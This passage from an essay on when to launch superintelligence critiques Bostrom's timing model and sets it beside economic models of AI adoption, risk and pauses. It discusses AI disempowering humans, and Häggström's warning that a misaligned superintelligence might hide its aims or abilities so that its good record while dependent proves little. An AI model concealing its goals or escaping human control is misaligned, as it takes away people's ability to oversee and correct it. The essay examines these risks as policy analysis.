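The only risk in Bostrom's model is that everyone dies. For the question of leverage, the model's most important omission is disempowerment. If AI systems took control but kept people healthy for 1,400 years, the launch would count as a success.

His formula allows for a change in the quality of life, but such a change makes little difference to the result. If life without influence were only a tenth as good as life today, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall only from 97 to 71 per cent, because people would live so many more years. The formula does not cover lives worse than death. A commenter on LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, thinks such lives are likely if a few powerful people control AI and can keep everyone else in servitude.

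Other objections concern what people want. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, writes that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, argues that if earlier generations had reasoned as Bostrom does, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

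Bostrom answers that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it deserves a place alongside other views. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. They do, but a government can care more about the living and still regard extinction as much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

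The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. He suspects that most people, asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life, would think the question absurd. This is a guess about public opinion that a survey could test.

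Another commenter recalculated the best waits for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. The risk would be about 6 per cent after 11 years, compared with 19 per cent after eight months. But roughly a quarter of the people now alive would die during the longer wait, at the death rate Bostrom assumes.

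The answer changes even more if the aim is the survival of humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the danger that something else destroys humanity first. With an invented figure of 0.1 per cent a year for that other danger, the same 20 per cent risk justifies waiting 29 years, during which about half the people now alive would die.

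Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, a wait of about 14 years, by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, a wait of that length is best in Bostrom's basic model when the initial risk is about 80 per cent, and in Binder's model, with the same invented figure for other dangers, when the initial risk is only about 4 per cent. People who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still disagree about the proposal because they disagree about whose lives count.

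Keeping humans' leverage might not delay new medicines as much as Bostrom's comparison implies. One commenter argues that people could gain very large benefits from AI without building autonomous superintelligence. A program that designs drugs doesn't need to run mines and power stations. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, perhaps from specialised AI, would make much longer delays to superintelligence worthwhile. Fewer people would die because of restraint if it limited self-sufficient AI and left medical research alone, though more general systems might find cures faster.

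### What economists assume about learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which many industries could adopt a new technology that may be difficult to abandon later, while society gradually learns how dangerous it is. They find that industries should adopt it slowly at first and typically speed up as people grow more confident in it. Companies left to themselves choose inefficiently because they do not pay for all the harm they might do to others.

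They also find that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. In that case, if AI became ten times as productive, a disaster would be ten times as bad. Faster progress would still make AI more useful, but people would have more to gain from finding out about the danger before relying on it.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harms by using AI, so delay teaches them nothing. He reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that they should generally adopt AI faster to find the problems sooner and enjoy the benefits in the meantime. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are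 hard to assess outside the real world.

Gans's argument is strongest when people can reverse the adoption. In an article for Business & Finance, he recommends small experiments that reveal harm while people can still contain it. In the earlier example, a trial at a hundredth of full scale would risk a loss of 1 instead of 100. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, the expected loss is 0.05, much less than the loss from waiting. A trial with the same 60 per cent chance of revealing the danger would be far better than a general delay.

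Small trials can show whether a hospital's AI gives bad advice or whether the staff can cope when it fails, but they are much less informative about a lapse in humanity's leverage. Nobody can run a small, reversible test of how AI systems would treat humans they no longer needed, because humans could still switch off any system in the test. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or abilities. If so, a long record of good behaviour by systems that depend on humans would be weak evidence of how self-sufficient systems would behave. Gans is probably right about most everyday harms, while Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits a lapse better, provided that researchers can learn about the danger without causing it.

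### How much risk economic growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long humanity should keep using an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and people should accept much more risk if AI would also reduce deaths from other causes.

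A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life today is worth six times a year's income, and people can either carry on as they are or take one gamble on AI that might kill everyone. In the first row of the table, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. In the second, each doubling adds half as much as the last.

| How extra income affects well-being | Highest acceptable risk if income rises tenfold | If income rises a thousandfold | If income rises tenfold and lives last twice as long |
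|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same | 28% | 54% | 64% |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 13% | 14% | 57% |

In the second row, no amount of money could justify a risk much above 14 per cent, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. Longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than income does. The economic case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mainly on medicine, where specialised AI might provide some of the benefit without a lapse.

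The same kind of reasoning gives a rough idea of how much to spend on reducing the risk. American government agencies commonly value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. These valuations come from small, ordinary risks, such as accidents at work, and people may value a risk to everyone differently. The calculation also assumes that the spending would work. A measure with only a one in ten chance of removing the risk would be worth $10,000 per person.

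### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a possible loss is large enough, even a minute chance of it can outweigh everything else. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2013 calculation that, if the future could contain 10 million billion people, reducing the risk to humanity's survival by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström wrote in 2016 that the prospect of politicians taking this claim literally made him extremely uneasy, and he feels the same about Bostrom's later argument for an early launch.

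Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but if the reward is large enough, multiplying it by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth gives an expected gain worth more than your wallet, so it seems you should hand it over.

If a one in a billion chance of destroying humanity is enough to justify restraint, the same reasoning can justify going ahead. Restraint might also have a one in a billion chance of destroying humanity, for instance by preventing AI from stopping a pandemic. Nobody can estimate chances that small well enough to know which is larger, so the calculation doesn't help us decide.

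Counting only people now alive avoids most of the difficulty, because a millionth of a percentage point of about 8 billion people is roughly 80 lives, far fewer than die in an hour. But it gives no weight to future generations, which is a serious drawback even if it makes the calculation simpler.

The argument for restraint doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. In the first example, where waiting means giving up 2, waiting is worthwhile if AI has more than a 3.3 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the loss from dangerous AI were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.33 per cent. Societies routinely prepare for floods and fires that are less likely than that in any given year. Someone who has to assume a loss of a trillion to justify restraint should be much less confident in the conclusion.

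### When people disagree about the danger

Informed people give very different estimates of the danger, and nobody can settle the disagreement by counting past cases. In the first example, the expected benefit of waiting is 60 times the chance that AI is dangerous. Someone who puts this chance at 1 per cent should expect a benefit of 0.6 and go ahead, while someone who puts it at 20 per cent should expect 12 and wait.

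Combining the estimates does not remove the disagreement. Suppose half of a group of experts put the chance at 0.1 per cent and the other half at 20 per cent. The ordinary average is about 10 per cent, which makes waiting worthwhile. Averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, as some forecasters do, gives about 1.6 per cent, in which case the government should go ahead. Both methods are respectable, so a government could choose whichever supports the policy it already prefers.

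Disagreement is also a reason to look for better evidence, although safety tests may provide it slowly. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe fails each test 10 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent risk fails 20 per cent of the time. If a developer thinks these two risk levels are equally likely and its system then passes ten tests in a row, the chance that the system is the safer one rises only from 50 to about 76 per cent. Tests are much better at detecting a system that is almost certain to cause disaster.

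Internal tests can still change decisions. OpenAI gave up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests. The company had kept the choice open, learned something and acted on it, as option value requires. However, the tests detected misbehaviour by one model and did not measure what a whole population of AI systems would do if humanity's leverage over AI lapsed.

### Restraint that only postpones the lapse

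If humans hold AI back for ten years, learn nothing, and then lose their leverage anyway, they have only delayed the loss. The delay still has some value because people keep their influence in the meantime. In the first example the expected loss is 5. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, a ten-year delay is worth about 1.3, less than the restraint's cost of 2. A twenty-year delay is worth about 2.2, but twenty years of restraint would probably cost more than 2.

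Postponement could also make the eventual lapse more dangerous. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause on AI development. When the pause ended, developers could use those improvements to make a sudden leap. Society would have had less practice with weaker systems and less time to react. To avoid this, governments would have to slow the production of chips as well as the training of models, which would add to the burden of restraint. People might also come to rely more on existing AI during the pause, making any later withdrawal of support more painful.

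Restraint can prevent the loss, not just postpone it, if people use the time for work that only needs to succeed once. Researchers might find a reliable way to check what an AI system is trying to do, or governments might agree on inspections that continue after the pause. If such work had a 50 per cent chance of removing the danger, it would be worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 in the example, more than the 2 given up through restraint.

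Bostrom's advice to move quickly and pause late would put most safety work in the period when researchers could study the most capable systems, but it assumes that humans will still be able to stop those systems. Better AI could end human leverage around the same time, especially if companies let it automate chip factories and power plants before the pause begins. A government following his advice would have to keep people running those facilities while AI research continued, so that it could still enforce a pause when researchers had the most to learn from one.
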